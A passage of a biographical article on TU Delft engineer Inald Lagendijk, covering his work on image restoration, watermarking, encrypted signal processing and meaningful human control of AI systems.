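# Inald Lagendijk: from signal processing to computing and society at TU Delft

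## Education, professorships and leadership posts at TU Delft

Reginald L. (Inald) Lagendijk (born 1962) is a Dutch electrical engineer who has worked at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) since 1985. He first worked on digital images and video, then on data protection, and later on the human control of artificial intelligence and the planning of Dutch AI research. His title in November 2024 was Distinguished Professor in Computing-based Society, according to his TU Delft profile, *Prof.dr.ir. R.L. (Inald) Lagendijk*. Computing-based Society is TU Delft's name for the study of how computing shapes society and how engineers should design for it. He is easily confused with the physicist Ad Lagendijk, who studies how light travels through materials and is also a member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences.

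Lagendijk sees a close connection between restoring blurred photographs and AI policy. In *Coaching connector*, a September 2025 interview with IPN, the platform that represents Dutch academic computer science, he explained that all his work concerns which part of a mass of data is essential. Restoring a damaged picture means trying to recover the essential part, compressing one means deciding what to keep, and securing one means deciding what to protect. A modern neural network also compresses vast amounts of data, and Lagendijk wants to know how it selects what matters.

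People looking back over forty years tend to see a single direction, so an older statement of the research is useful. The VideoLectures speaker profile *Inald Lagendijk*, which lists only talks from 2009, gives the research question as how to represent images, video and audio so that they take little storage, survive transmission errors, remain easy to find in large collections and resist unauthorised use. This already includes most of the themes that connect his career, but not AI, which seems to have been added later.

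### Signal processing and the Delft degrees

A signal is any measured quantity that varies over time or space, such as the voltage on a telephone line or the brightness across a photograph. Sampling turns the signal into a list or grid of numbers. Signal processing is the mathematics engineers use to clean, compress, search or protect those numbers.

A black-and-white photograph can be stored as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. Neighbouring points usually have nearly the same brightness, so a program can store the first value in a row and then only the differences, which are mostly small and take up less space. To show the picture, the program adds the differences back up.

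In the 1980s, signal processing belonged to electrical engineering because the commercially important signals were electrical. Lagendijk recalled for IPN that telecommunications was the main application. Researchers asked how to send telephone signals, which were still analogue, efficiently through cables, and whether a receiver could recover what a disturbance had wiped out. Signal processing groups in electrical engineering then did this research, much of which computer vision departments do now. According to the interview, computer science was not yet a separate field of study when Lagendijk went to university. Lagendijk liked technical problems and making things, so chose electrical engineering at Delft and soon became fascinated by information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a message carries and how reliably a channel can transmit it.

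Lagendijk received a master's degree in 1985 and joined Delft's Information and Communication Theory Group the same year. Lagendijk became an assistant professor at a self-described "very young age", before completing a PhD in 1990. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *R. L. (Inald) Lagendijk* lists Jan Biemond, a Delft specialist in image restoration, as the adviser. The thesis, *Iterative Identification and Restoration of Images*, deals with estimating an original picture from a blurred and noisy recording. Springer also published the thesis as a book.

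In 1999 TU Delft gave Lagendijk an Antoni van Leeuwenhoek professorship. Casimir Research School's *Lieven Vandersypen receives Antoni van Leeuwenhoek professorship (TU Delft)* describes these chairs as a way to make outstanding young scientists professors so that they can realise their full potential, and TU Delft's *Gary Steele and Leo DiCarlo appointed as AvL-professors* (2018) gives the same purpose. Lagendijk turned 37 in April 1999 and became a full professor at that age, so the named chair and the promotion were very probably the same step. The promotion also brought leadership of the Information and Communication Theory Group, which Lagendijk had joined as a new graduate fourteen years earlier.

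### Honours

Two of the honours are for research, and both came within ten years of the professorship. The IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, made Lagendijk a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in its class of 2007 "for Contributions to Image Processing". In 2009 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) elected Lagendijk a member. Both dates come from TU Delft. The academy covers every academic field, selects its members for academic achievement, and advises the Dutch government on developments in the academic world. It had just over 200 regular members when it appointed 28 new ones in May 2009, according to the University of Groningen's *Four faculty professors appointed to KNAW* (2009). Both honours came before Lagendijk's work on national AI plans, which began in 2018.

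Lagendijk is also a member of the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, and was a member of the Netherlands Academy of Technology and Innovation (AcTI), which Lagendijk has described as a gathering of influential engineers from business and science. AcTI became the Netherlands Academy of Engineering (NAE), and Lagendijk sat on its founding board, which was more a working role than an honour. TU Delft's newspaper, Delta, covers this history in *NAE is aiming to be an engineering academy with momentum* (2023). The NAE was officially founded on 14 December 2022, and two ministries promised it €500,000 a year for nine years. In November 2023 it installed its first 62 fellows, twelve of them with ties to TU Delft.

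Lagendijk, a member of the existing academy, the KNAW, explained to Delta why the country needed another one. The KNAW gives excellent advice, Lagendijk said, but the engineering disciplines, which turn scientific knowledge into innovations and physical things, "are less well represented there". Asked how the new academy would improve matters, Lagendijk said nobody could tell yet, because the board had built a structure and the fellows would have to decide what to do with it.

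### Running a department

From 2011 to 2018 Lagendijk headed Intelligent Systems, one of the two computer science departments in the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science (EEMCS), which is one of TU Delft's eight faculties. According to TU Delft's self-assessment of its computer science (2021), the dean of the faculty appoints each department head from among the full professors. The head reports to the dean and is responsible for the department's staff and budget. The head also oversees the department's sections, which typically have five to eight academic staff and are each led by an associate or full professor. Intelligent Systems had five sections by 2021 (TU Delft, 2021).

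The second half of Lagendijk's term fell in a period of fast growth. Between 2015 and 2020 the two departments together grew from 54 to 72 faculty members and from 105 to 165 PhD students, while the number of students more than doubled. TU Delft admits that recruiting and keeping staff was very hard, because computer scientists were in demand everywhere and the teaching load was high. These figures cover both departments and run two years past the end of Lagendijk's headship, so they show the conditions he worked in but are weak evidence of how well any one person did the job. By 2021 Alan Hanjalic was head of Intelligent Systems and Lucas van Vliet was dean. The university lists no deanship among Lagendijk's posts.

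During the headship, from 2013 to 2016, Lagendijk also directed the faculty's External Relations and Valorization team. "Valorization" is the Dutch policy term for putting research to use outside the university. At Delft, this includes laboratories that companies pay for. The bank ING, the chemicals firm DSM and the travel site Booking.com each funded a computer science laboratory for five years in the period that the self-assessment covers.

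Lagendijk's later posts were smaller in scale. Lagendijk chaired the Cybersecurity group from 2019 to 2021 and was still a member in November 2024. In 2020 Lagendijk became chair of the EEMCS career development committee, which the university listed as a current post in 2024. This role fits the staffing problem of those years, when the computer science departments counted acquiring, developing and retaining academic talent among their most important goals.

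Alongside this work, Lagendijk was scientific director of the Dutch technical universities' joint ICT institute from 2012 to 2018. From 2018 he led AiTech, Delft's programme on meaningful human control of autonomous systems, and coordinated the Dutch universities' joint Digital Society programme.

### Distinguished Professor

TU Delft appointed Lagendijk Distinguished Professor in December 2017, shortly before his headship ended. The university reserves the title for full professors who are important figureheads in their field, both inside and outside Delft (*Inald Lagendijk has been appointed Distinguished Professor*, TU Delft, 2018). Four others held it at the time, in biobased economy, materials science, science education, and civil engineering and geosciences.

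TU Delft awarded Lagendijk the distinction for "designing and defining the new focus area Computing-based Society", whereas the IEEE had honoured contributions to image processing ten years earlier. Lagendijk then took a chair in the new field. Lagendijk's interest in the subject predated its name, and in 2008 Lagendijk had given the lecture *Get Real! Reflections on Trustworthy Virtuality* at the Dies Natalis, the university's anniversary celebration.

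### Teaching

Lagendijk has lectured in electrical engineering and computer science since 1990, on subjects including probability and statistics, video compression, watermarking and computer vision. Lagendijk also wrote the Dutch-language textbook *Statistical Signal Processing*, which covers signals that engineers can describe only through averages and probabilities, such as noise on a line.

Lagendijk also developed VCDemo, a free program for courses on image and video compression. It covers the techniques roughly in order of difficulty, starting with sampling and DPCM, which stores differences between neighbouring values, much as in the photograph example above. It then moves to JPEG, the common format for photographs, and finally to the MPEG standard for video and the embedded zerotree wavelet method. The zerotree method orders the data from coarse to fine, so a program can cut the file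 off at almost any point and still show a usable picture. TU Delft calls VCDemo an "often downloaded tool" but gives no download figures.

As of 2024, Lagendijk had supervised or co-supervised more than 40 completed PhD theses. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, which relies on submissions, lists only three, from 2004 and 2006. It omits Zekeriya Erkin's *Secure Signal Processing*, on cryptographic methods for handling multimedia without exposing private data. Lagendijk was its *promotor*, the professor who formally approves a Dutch thesis. Erkin became a regular co-author, and the two were still publishing together in 2024.

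Lagendijk was external examiner for the electrical engineering programme at Trinity College Dublin from 2017 to 2019. The TU Delft profile page also includes slides for computer scientists, based on successful applications, on how to write a proposal for a personal research grant.

### Leaving research for agenda-setting, and staying out of industry

Lagendijk told IPN that the move away from research was deliberate. The early career had gone quickly, and after ten years of research and publishing as a professor "you start looking for new challenges". Work on large national and European projects had led to invitations to join evaluation committees and steering groups. Lagendijk thought one more person would make less difference in research, where plenty of talented young researchers could supervise students and write papers just as well, or better. Fewer people, by implication, could draw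 up a research agenda and get rival parties to agree on it. Lagendijk had turned out to be rather good at this and enjoyed it.

The change seems to have been more gradual than the interview suggests. Ten years as a professor would put it at about 2009, but Lagendijk had chaired the board of Freeband, a national research programme on communication technology, since 2004. Lagendijk also continued to do research. The survey of encrypted signal processing that TU Delft counts among the key publications dates from 2013, and a paper on hiding the routes of goods in supply chains appeared in 2024. But the working week was divided differently. Bringing parties together, for example in partnerships between universities and companies, has been a large part of the job for "the past fifteen years or so", in Lagendijk's words.

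Lagendijk turned down several offers from industry solely because of teaching. "I am a natural teacher, a compulsive explainer," said Lagendijk, who described taking a week-long theatre course in Maastricht to become a better lecturer. The theatre people bluntly criticised Lagendijk's posture and unconscious facial expressions. Lagendijk found the experience extremely confronting and recommends it to others.

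Lagendijk is equally blunt on committees. He warns people who ask for his help that he will also give his honest opinion rather than simply agree, and that they are free to ignore it.

In that interview Lagendijk expected to retire from the university "in a couple of years" and hoped to keep coaching young researchers afterwards. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a farewell lecture. Lagendijk has already given up some outside work, stepping down in December 2024 as captain of science, the academic member of the government's ICT innovation team. The university still listed that post as a current position in November 2024.

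## Research on restoring, marking and encrypting images and data

### Restoring a blurred picture

Lagendijk's PhD was about repairing photographs that nobody can take again, or that would cost too much to take better, such as images from a telescope. Engineers describe such a picture with a short equation:

g = d*f + w

Here g is the recorded picture, f the original, d the blur and w the noise, such as film grain. The star stands for convolution, in which every point of the original spreads over its neighbours in the pattern d, and the overlapping spots add up. If the camera moves sideways during the exposure so that each point smears over nine pixels, d gives each of those pixels one ninth of the point's brightness.

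Restoration means recovering the original picture, f, from the degraded one, g. Any picture is a sum of waves, from coarse ones (slow changes in brightness) to fine ones (edges and texture). Blur multiplies each wave by a factor, usually smallest for the fine waves. Dividing each wave by its factor is the obvious way to reverse the blur, but it also amplifies the noise. In *Iterative Methods for Image Deblurring*, Biemond, Lagendijk and Mersereau tried this on a standard test photograph of a cameraman, which they had blurred by computer. They had also added noise with a variance 10,000 times smaller than the picture's. The restored picture was 16.5 decibels further from the original than the blurred one, which means the squared error had grown about 45 times.

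Their alternative was to make many small corrections:

f(k+1) = f(k) + b(g − d*f(k))

The program blurs its current estimate f(k), subtracts the result from the recorded picture, and adds a fraction b of the difference to the estimate. The idea goes back at least to the 1930s. With more repetitions, the estimate approaches the same noisy picture as the division gives, so the user has to stop the program early.

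Suppose a blur cuts a single wave to 0.1 of its strength. If the program starts from a blank estimate, f(0) = 0, with b = 1, then after k steps it has recovered a share 1 − 0.9^k of the wave and multiplied the noise by 10(1 − 0.9^k).

| Steps | Signal recovered | Noise multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 15 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 9.9 |
| Full inversion | 100% | 10 |

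Within this one wave, signal and noise grow together, so stopping early does not improve their ratio. Stopping early helps because different waves recover at different speeds. A coarse wave that the blur reduces only to 0.9 of its strength is almost fully restored after five steps. A very fine wave that the blur reduces to 0.01 contains little except noise, which full inversion would multiply by 100 but five steps multiply by only 4.9. Stopping early therefore restores most of the recoverable detail while preventing noise in the finest waves from ruining the picture.

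It is hard to know when to stop, because the best number of steps is usually unknown in advance. On the cameraman image, the measured error was lowest after about 250 steps, an improvement of 5.7 decibels, but Biemond and colleagues thought the picture looked best after 4,000. The iteration was no more accurate than the standard filters of the time, which improved the same picture by 5.6 to 6.2 decibels, but it had practical advantages. A user can watch the picture improve and stop when it looks right, and the program never has to compute the inverse of the blur. It can also enforce known facts at each step, such as that brightness is never negative. On a defocused page of text, tighter limits on the allowed brightness gave better restorations.

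### When nobody knows the blur

The iteration needs d, but the owner of a blurred photograph rarely knows exactly how far the lens was out of focus. In *Identification and Restoration of Noisy Blurred Images Using the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm*, Lagendijk, Biemond and Boekee (1990) estimated the blur from the damaged picture itself. The problem is circular because the blur would be easy to find if the original were known, and the original could be estimated if the blur were known, but both are unknown.

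Expectation-maximization avoids this by alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, the program uses its current guess of the blur and noise level to estimate the original image and the remaining uncertainty. In the maximization step, it uses that result to choose the blur, noise level and statistical description of the image that best explain the recorded picture. The two steps then repeat, and each round makes the recorded picture more probable under the model. The basic version only has to solve linear equations, and the restored picture is a by-product. The procedure can settle on a wrong answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters. More than one blur can also fit the same picture, so the method requires the blur to be symmetric and to preserve total brightness.

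They first blurred the cameraman picture with small patterns of three by three pixels and added noise at 30 decibels, meaning that the picture's variance was 1,000 times that of the noise. For a uniform blur, the estimates lay between 0.102 and 0.114, where the correct value was 0.111. Larger blurs had too many unknown values for this to work, so Lagendijk and colleagues assumed that the type of blur was known and estimated only its size. For bell-shaped blurs of width 1.00 and 2.00, the program found 0.978 and 1.988. Very slight blurs were harder to estimate because they barely change the picture. A width of 0.30 came out as 0.365, with a noise estimate almost six times too high. Lagendijk and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 decibels, where the variance ratio is 100.

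In all but one of these tests, the computer had made the blur according to the same model that the program assumed, which made the task easier than it would be with real photographs. The exception was a photograph of a moving train. The program estimated a smear of 8.31 pixels, in line with the 8 or 9 that earlier researchers had found by another method. It used only the blurred part of the picture because it assumes the same blur everywhere.

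This work became the thesis and then a 208-page book, *Iterative Identification and Restoration of Images* (Lagendijk and Biemond, 1991). The book's chapter on iteration treats early stopping as a form of regularization, which means making an unstable calculation stable by adding outside knowledge or limits. Restoration remained part of Lagendijk's research for another decade. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Reginald L. Lagendijk*, includes a 1999 paper on removing flicker from old films.

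### From compression to hidden marks

After the PhD, Lagendijk moved to compression. Some of the resulting techniques are now so common that "we no longer teach them", Lagendijk told IPN. Once compression made films and music small enough to fit on a disc, anyone could make digital copies as good as the originals. Lagendijk gave this as the reason for moving into security.

Encryption protects a film only until the buyer decrypts it to watch it, but a watermark stays in the picture afterwards. It can identify the film's owner, carry a no-copy instruction for recorders, or identify the customer whose copy leaked. Lagendijk, Gerrit Langelaar and Iwan Setyawan published a journal overview of watermarking in 2000.

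The simplest watermark is a faint layer of noise that only looks random. A secret key sets a number generator, which gives half the pixels the value +1 and the other half −1. The owner multiplies this pattern by a small strength k and adds it to the brightness values. To test a picture later, the owner generates the pattern again from the key, multiplies each pixel by its +1 or −1, and takes the average, which is called the correlation. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values nearly cancel out. In a marked picture, the watermark raises the average by k, because each added +k is multiplied by +1 and each added −k by −1.

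Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels around the mean. Chance alone then moves the average by about 0.5. A watermark of strength 2, on a scale of 256 brightness levels, moves it by 2, which is four times as much and hard to mistake for chance. A different key produces a different pattern and a result near zero.

A larger k strengthens the mark and makes detection more reliable, but the pattern begins to show as grain, especially in smooth areas such as sky. JPEG compression can remove a weak mark, because it saves space by discarding faint detail that people hardly notice, and a good watermark is that kind of detail. Longer messages make matters worse because each bit has fewer pixels.

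Langelaar and Lagendijk (2001), in *Optimal Differential Energy Watermarking*, faced the same trade-off with a different technique. Their method works on the frequency values that JPEG and MPEG files use to store a picture. It compares two groups of blocks and removes fine detail from one, and the choice of group encodes a 0 or a 1. Removing more detail helps the mark survive when someone compresses the file again, but raises the chance of visible damage. Lagendijk also studied how to remove watermarks, and dblp lists a 1998 paper he wrote with Langelaar and Biemond on filtering out noise-pattern watermarks.

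### Calculating on data that nobody can read

After watermarking, which protects a company's films from its customers, the next problem was how to protect customers' data from the company. Erkin, Piva and colleagues, including Lagendijk, observed in *Protection and retrieval of encrypted multimedia content* (2007) that engineers normally treat encryption and processing as separate, successive steps. In practice, a server then has to decrypt data before processing them, so whoever runs the server can read them.

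In *Encrypted signal processing for privacy protection*, Lagendijk, Erkin and Barni (2013) argued for processing data without decrypting it. Face recognition and personal recommendations need sensitive information, and a company that runs them on remote servers can abuse it. If the server can do the same calculation on encrypted data, the user gets the service without the company seeing the input. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares this to a locked box with built-in gloves. Someone can handle the contents without seeing them, but only the person with the key can open the box and look at the result.

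The Delft work relied largely on the Paillier system, a form of homomorphic encryption that can add. A toy version shows how it works. Choose two secret primes, 3 and 5, and publish their product n = 15 together with g = n + 1 = 16. To encrypt a number m, pick a random r and compute

c = g^m · r^n, keeping only the remainder after division by n² = 225.

With r = 2, the number 3 encrypts to 53. With r = 7, the number 4 encrypts to 223. Someone who knows neither original number can multiply the two codes to get 53 × 223 = 11,819. Dividing this by 225 leaves a remainder of 119, which decrypts to 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

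This works because 16^3 × 16^4 = 16^7, so multiplying the codes adds the exponents, and the exponents are the hidden numbers. The random parts merge into another random part. To decrypt, the owner of the key uses the secret primes to find the number 4, the smallest number that both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1 divide. Raising 119 to the fourth power leaves 196 after division by 225, and this step removes the random part. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 13. Multiplying by 4 gives 52, which leaves 7 after division by 15. (The second 4 is there because 4 × 4 leaves 1 after division by 15, so it undoes the effect of the fourth power.)

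The server can also multiply a hidden number by a number it knows, by raising the code to that power. For example, squaring 53 leaves 109, which decrypts to 6. The server cannot multiply two hidden numbers with each other, which constrains everything built on the system. Because 15 is easy to factor, real keys use an n of a thousand bits or more, about 300 decimal digits.

### Recognising an encrypted face

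In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition* (2009), Erkin, Guajardo, Lagendijk and three others built a system that checks whether a face in Alice's photograph is in Bob's database. Alice should learn little beyond the answer, and Bob should learn nothing. They described it as the first face recognition system with strong cryptographic protection of this kind.

The face recognition program uses Eigenfaces, a method from 1991. It subtracts an average face from the photograph and describes the rest as a mixture of twelve standard patterns, so twelve numbers represent a picture of 10,304 pixels. The program then looks for the closest set of numbers in the database and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold.

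In the encrypted version, Alice encrypts every pixel with her own key and sends the codes to Bob. Bob knows the average face and the patterns, so he can compute the twelve numbers using only additions and multiplications by known values, but he cannot read the results.

Bob then needs Alice's help to compute the distances, which requires squaring hidden numbers. He adds a random number r to each hidden value x and sends her the sum. She decrypts each sum, sees only a meaningless number, squares it, and returns the encrypted total of the squares. Since (x + r)² − 2rx − r² = x², and Bob knows r, he can remove the extra terms without learning x.

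Finally, Bob has to find the smallest of the encrypted distances. He and Alice compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, using a separate protocol that again hides the numbers from both. Alice helps Bob obtain a fresh encryption of the smaller distance in each pair, so he cannot tell from the codes which of the two it was. They include the threshold as an extra entry with the identity 0, so there is no match if the threshold wins. Alice decrypts the identity of the overall winner.

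The test data were 400 pictures of 40 people, ten of each, all upright, facing the camera and against a dark background. Eight pictures of each person went into the database and the other two were used for testing. The system classified about 96% correctly, the same as the version without encryption. One search among 320 pictures took about 40 seconds on a 2009 workstation, or 18 seconds if the computer prepared the random parts of the codes beforehand. Both parties ran on the same machine, so these times leave out network delays.

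This is good evidence that encryption need not reduce accuracy. But recognising 40 cooperative people in front of a plain background is much easier than recognising people at an airport, the paper's example, so the result is weak evidence about that use.

### What the protection costs

Encryption makes data much larger. In the 2009 system, an 8-bit pixel became a 2,048-bit code, 256 times the size, and a search among 320 pictures required Alice and Bob to exchange about 7.25 megabytes. Searches also take longer as the database grows. At the rate Erkin and Guajardo reported, a search among a million faces would take about 15 hours and transfer about 14.5 gigabytes.

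Before the end of 2009, Sadeghi, Schneider and Wehrenberg (2009) presented an improved scheme in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition* that needed substantially less computation and communication. Lagendijk and Erkin worked on data packing, which puts several small numbers into one code. For example, 3 and 4 can be stored together as 3004. Adding 2005 gives 5009, so one addition computes both 3 + 2 and 4 + 5. dblp lists packing papers from 2012, for private recommendations, and from 2018.

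However, encrypted data still takes up much more space, which Nokia calls a common challenge of homomorphic encryption in describing a system that mixes encrypted audio on a server. The system shrinks the audio up to 128 times before encrypting it, in a way that still lets the server add the streams together. Compression thus helps make the encryption practical, and Lagendijk had worked on both compression and data protection. Nokia also advertises its encryption as safe against quantum computers, which Paillier is not, since a machine that could factor n would break it. By 2025–2026 the approach had reached industrial engineering, but engineers still had to design around the added size.

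### What encryption leaves open

Even perfect encryption does not hide what people can infer from a published result. If a company publishes the total salary of ten employees, and then the total for the nine who remain after one leaves, anyone can subtract to find the salary of the person who left. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to the results. Formally, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection and less accurate results. Lagendijk came to differential privacy late. His only paper in dblp with the term in its title is *Trajectory Hiding and Sharing for Supply Chains with Differential Privacy*, written with Tianyu Li, Li Xu and Erkin for the 2023 ESORICS security conference. Most of his later privacy papers use encryption, with applications such as smart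 electricity meters (2016) and tests for disease risk (2020).

The more serious objection is that encryption hides the inputs of a calculation but does not establish whether the calculation is fair or its purpose legitimate. In the airport example, Bob is the police and Alice is the company that runs the airport, so the traveller is not a party to the protocol. The protocol stops the police from building profiles of everyone who passes through, which is a real gain, but the airport company still has the image of the traveller's face and receives the result. The protocol does not cover whether the traveller agreed, who put the names in the database, or what happens after a false match.

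The system also repeats the mistakes of Eigenfaces, the method it uses. If Eigenfaces does worse on some groups of people, the encrypted version will too, and Bob cannot notice because he never sees a result. An auditor would need access to outcomes that the protocol was designed to hide. Privacy protection may also make people accept surveillance they would otherwise refuse. Erkin and Guajardo meant the system for cases where face recognition is "beneficial for society but too privacy intrusive", which leaves someone else to decide what is beneficial.

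The protocol also assumes that both sides follow the rules, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. The paper describes this as reasonable for the police and an airport because both have reputations to protect. The protocol would need further safeguards with less trustworthy parties.

I think none of this refutes the claim that data can be used without being exposed.

The claim holds only for particular calculations between parties who follow the protocol, and these calculations take extra time and bandwidth.

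### The old question in neural networks

Eigenfaces is a form of compression. It reduces 10,304 pixels to twelve numbers by keeping the patterns along which the training faces differ most. In the 2009 tests, using more than twelve numbers brought no significant gain.

Neural networks do not come with such an explanation. In 2025, Lagendijk raised with IPN the question of how a network selects what is essential. Without such an explanation, this is much harder to answer than it was for Eigenfaces. Lagendijk called the step from the earlier work into AI a natural one.

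## The case for building human control into AI systems

Encryption can hide a traveller's face from the police, but it does not settle who is responsible when the face-recognition system reports a false match. Since about 2017, many of Lagendijk's public statements have dealt with who controls an automated decision and who is responsible for it. His interest in trust began earlier. TU Delft's *166th Dies Natalis* (2008) dates his anniversary lecture on trustworthy virtuality to 11 January 2008.

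### A digital society has to be constructed

In November 2017 the Dutch universities presented Digital Society, a joint research agenda whose seven themes included democracy, health, work and security. Lagendijk coordinated the programme with Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Sally Wyatt of Maastricht, according to Maastricht University's *Sally Wyatt to coordinate VSNU 'Digital Society' initiative*.

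Lagendijk explained the reason for the programme in *Inald Lagendijk*, an interview with the alliance of Leiden, Delft and Erasmus universities. Digitisation is "not something that just happens to us, it has to be constructed", he said, so people need to think carefully about what they want from it. He thought news coverage of digitisation was too negative given its benefits, and he wanted scientists to help people approach both the opportunities and the risks positively.

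The claim is most convincing for engineers and the organisations that order software from them. A job seeker whose application goes through a screening program has very little part in shaping digitisation. For that person it does just happen, unless someone has designed the program with job seekers in mind.

About 40 professors put time into Digital Society. The universities paid for it at first and hoped to attract enough outside money for it to run independently. More than 300 people attended its first conference in November 2018, according to Leiden University's *E-zine on the national research programme 'the Digital Society'* (2018). The programme scheduled another conference for 10 November 2026 in Utrecht.

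### From codes of conduct to engineering

AiTech grew out of this programme. Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft, asked Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics of information technology, how Delft could contribute. Delta's *Human control of artificial intelligence* describes how the two walked around the campus and found AI already in use in decision support programs, robots, drones and almost self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when pressed, most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would do.

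Lagendijk told Delta that everyone faced the same questions about how to keep control, understand the system and justify its decisions. Many people were already working on the legal and ethical side. Institutions were issuing "thou shalt" codes of conduct, he said, but paid little attention to "how to technically achieve it".

If an ethics code only requires a hiring program to be fair, the programmer still has to decide whether that means selecting the same share of men and women or the same share of *qualified* men and women, which can give different results. Somebody also has to define "qualified" and decide what happens to borderline cases. Lagendijk raised the problem again in a talk announced in KNAW's *De digitale samenleving* (2019). Written guidelines eventually have to be turned into software that still delivers the service people want. The abstract leaves open whether that is possible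 at all.

AiTech started in 2018 with €2 million, half from the university's Executive Board and half from the four faculties involved. The money paid for eight postdocs for two years, each working in two faculties and at a shared centre. Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control over applied AI, define that control in a measurable way for one case, and lead to a technical application.

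Lagendijk said he would be delighted with "four or five examples" in which the team had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems. He saw this as the university's task: "Not just to issue warnings; but also to develop solutions."

### What makes control meaningful

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for what a weapon did. In TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?*, AiTech defined it as a way to affect the outcome so that people can take responsibility and act on it.

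Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn this idea into requirements that engineers can use. Lagendijk is the last of the thirteen authors, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in 2022. It builds on two conditions from earlier work by Van den Hoven and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity.
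- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it, both technically and morally.

One of the paper's two cases is an imaginary employer that uses automated video interviews, hoping to save money and discriminate less. A program trained on interviews with current employees and on their annual appraisals scores candidates on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Everyone who scores above the employer's pass mark goes through to the next round. Candidates never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation.

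Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list four properties that such a system needs, the first of which is a "moral operational design domain". In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated car is designed to drive itself. The moral version adds what the system *ought* to do, in the sense that a hammer ought to drive nails even though it can serve as a weapon. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination, while candidates may want a say in how they present themselves. Scoring candidates' faces could therefore fall outside the domain, even if the scores predicted performance well. The designers may also conclude that AI is unacceptable for the task.

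The AI's model of the task must also be compatible with people's understanding of it. In hiring, they mainly need to agree on what counts as competence, because words like "teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs. If managers at this company have always given talkative employees good appraisals, the program will treat talkativeness as competence. Without explanations of the program's decisions, neither the employer nor the candidates would notice.

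Third, people should be responsible only for things they have authority over, and should have authority only over things they are able to control. The employer has authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, but it cannot see where the scores come from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a manager who merely signs off on the program's recommendations may be unable to exercise that authority. They compare this with a driver who has final authority over a self-driving car but has stopped paying attention.

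The last property is a link between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Whoever sets the pass mark should realise at the time that this is a moral decision. If a rejected candidate later complains, the company should be able to find out who set the mark, who chose the training interviews and who decided to use the program. This gets difficult when many people and several programs have contributed.

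The imaginary employer does badly on all four. A better employer might ignore applicants' faces, agree with job seekers and managers on what the job requires, and give reasons with every score. It would also keep a record of its decisions and give managers time to watch some of the rejected interviews.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider these properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and they leave open how much of each is enough. They also point out that people can have full control over a system and use it unethically.

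In a lecture to the Bataafsch Society, reported by Wassink in *'AI system should know its own limits'*, Lagendijk also said that because every AI system makes mistakes, designers should make systems aware of their own limitations. When a task falls outside its domain, the system should pass the decision to a responsible person. Lagendijk said no system could do this yet. The hiring example suggests why it is hard. The program scores every candidate, including those unlike anyone in its training data, and the score doesn't show which candidates those are.

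### What AiTech delivered

Lagendijk directed AiTech until 2021. He opened and closed its first symposium in September 2019. TU Delft's news page for AiTech lists the programme's main results up to July 2022. Evgeni Aizenberg and Van den Hoven published a method for working with the people affected to turn human rights into design requirements. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert presented work on estimating people's values and norms. Master's student Jeroen ter Haar Romenij designed a job-search platform on which job seekers and employers describe work in terms of tasks, so that they use the same language. The last of these results was the paper on the four properties.

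AiTech did well at defining meaningful human control but less well at building it into systems, given the hope of four or five examples. The job-search platform comes closest, but it was a student's design project. Both cases in the 2022 paper are imaginary, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the properties do not immediately translate into concrete design guidelines. A news page can leave things out, but working systems were the programme's stated goal and would probably have appeared there.

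The work continued after Lagendijk's directorship. On 1 October 2024 TU Delft opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control and launched a research handbook on the subject. TU Delft's *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024) credits AiTech and related projects with influencing "key policy documents by Dutch and EU authorities", but does not name the documents. The centre is meant to connect researchers with practitioners who want to design and assess systems under meaningful human control, which suggests that putting the idea into practice still needs work.

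*AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by two of the 2022 authors and a third Delft researcher, also complicates the theory. It returns to the hammer example. Owning a hammer also inclines people to hammer things, so the tool influences the person who is supposed to control it. Widely used technology also becomes hard to give up, because institutions and habits form around it. Kuilman gives the example of how much would have to change for people to live without cars. An employer that has dismissed its screening staff because a program does their work may likewise find it hard to stop using the program, even if it has the formal authority to do so.

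### Do people correct the machine?

Lagendijk's position depends on people being able to step in when an AI system goes wrong. Experiments suggest that people often fail to step in, even when warned.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work for the European Commission, ran the largest of these tests for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play "applicants". For the hiring part, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. They then trained two programs to predict who would do well. One used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" one left both out.

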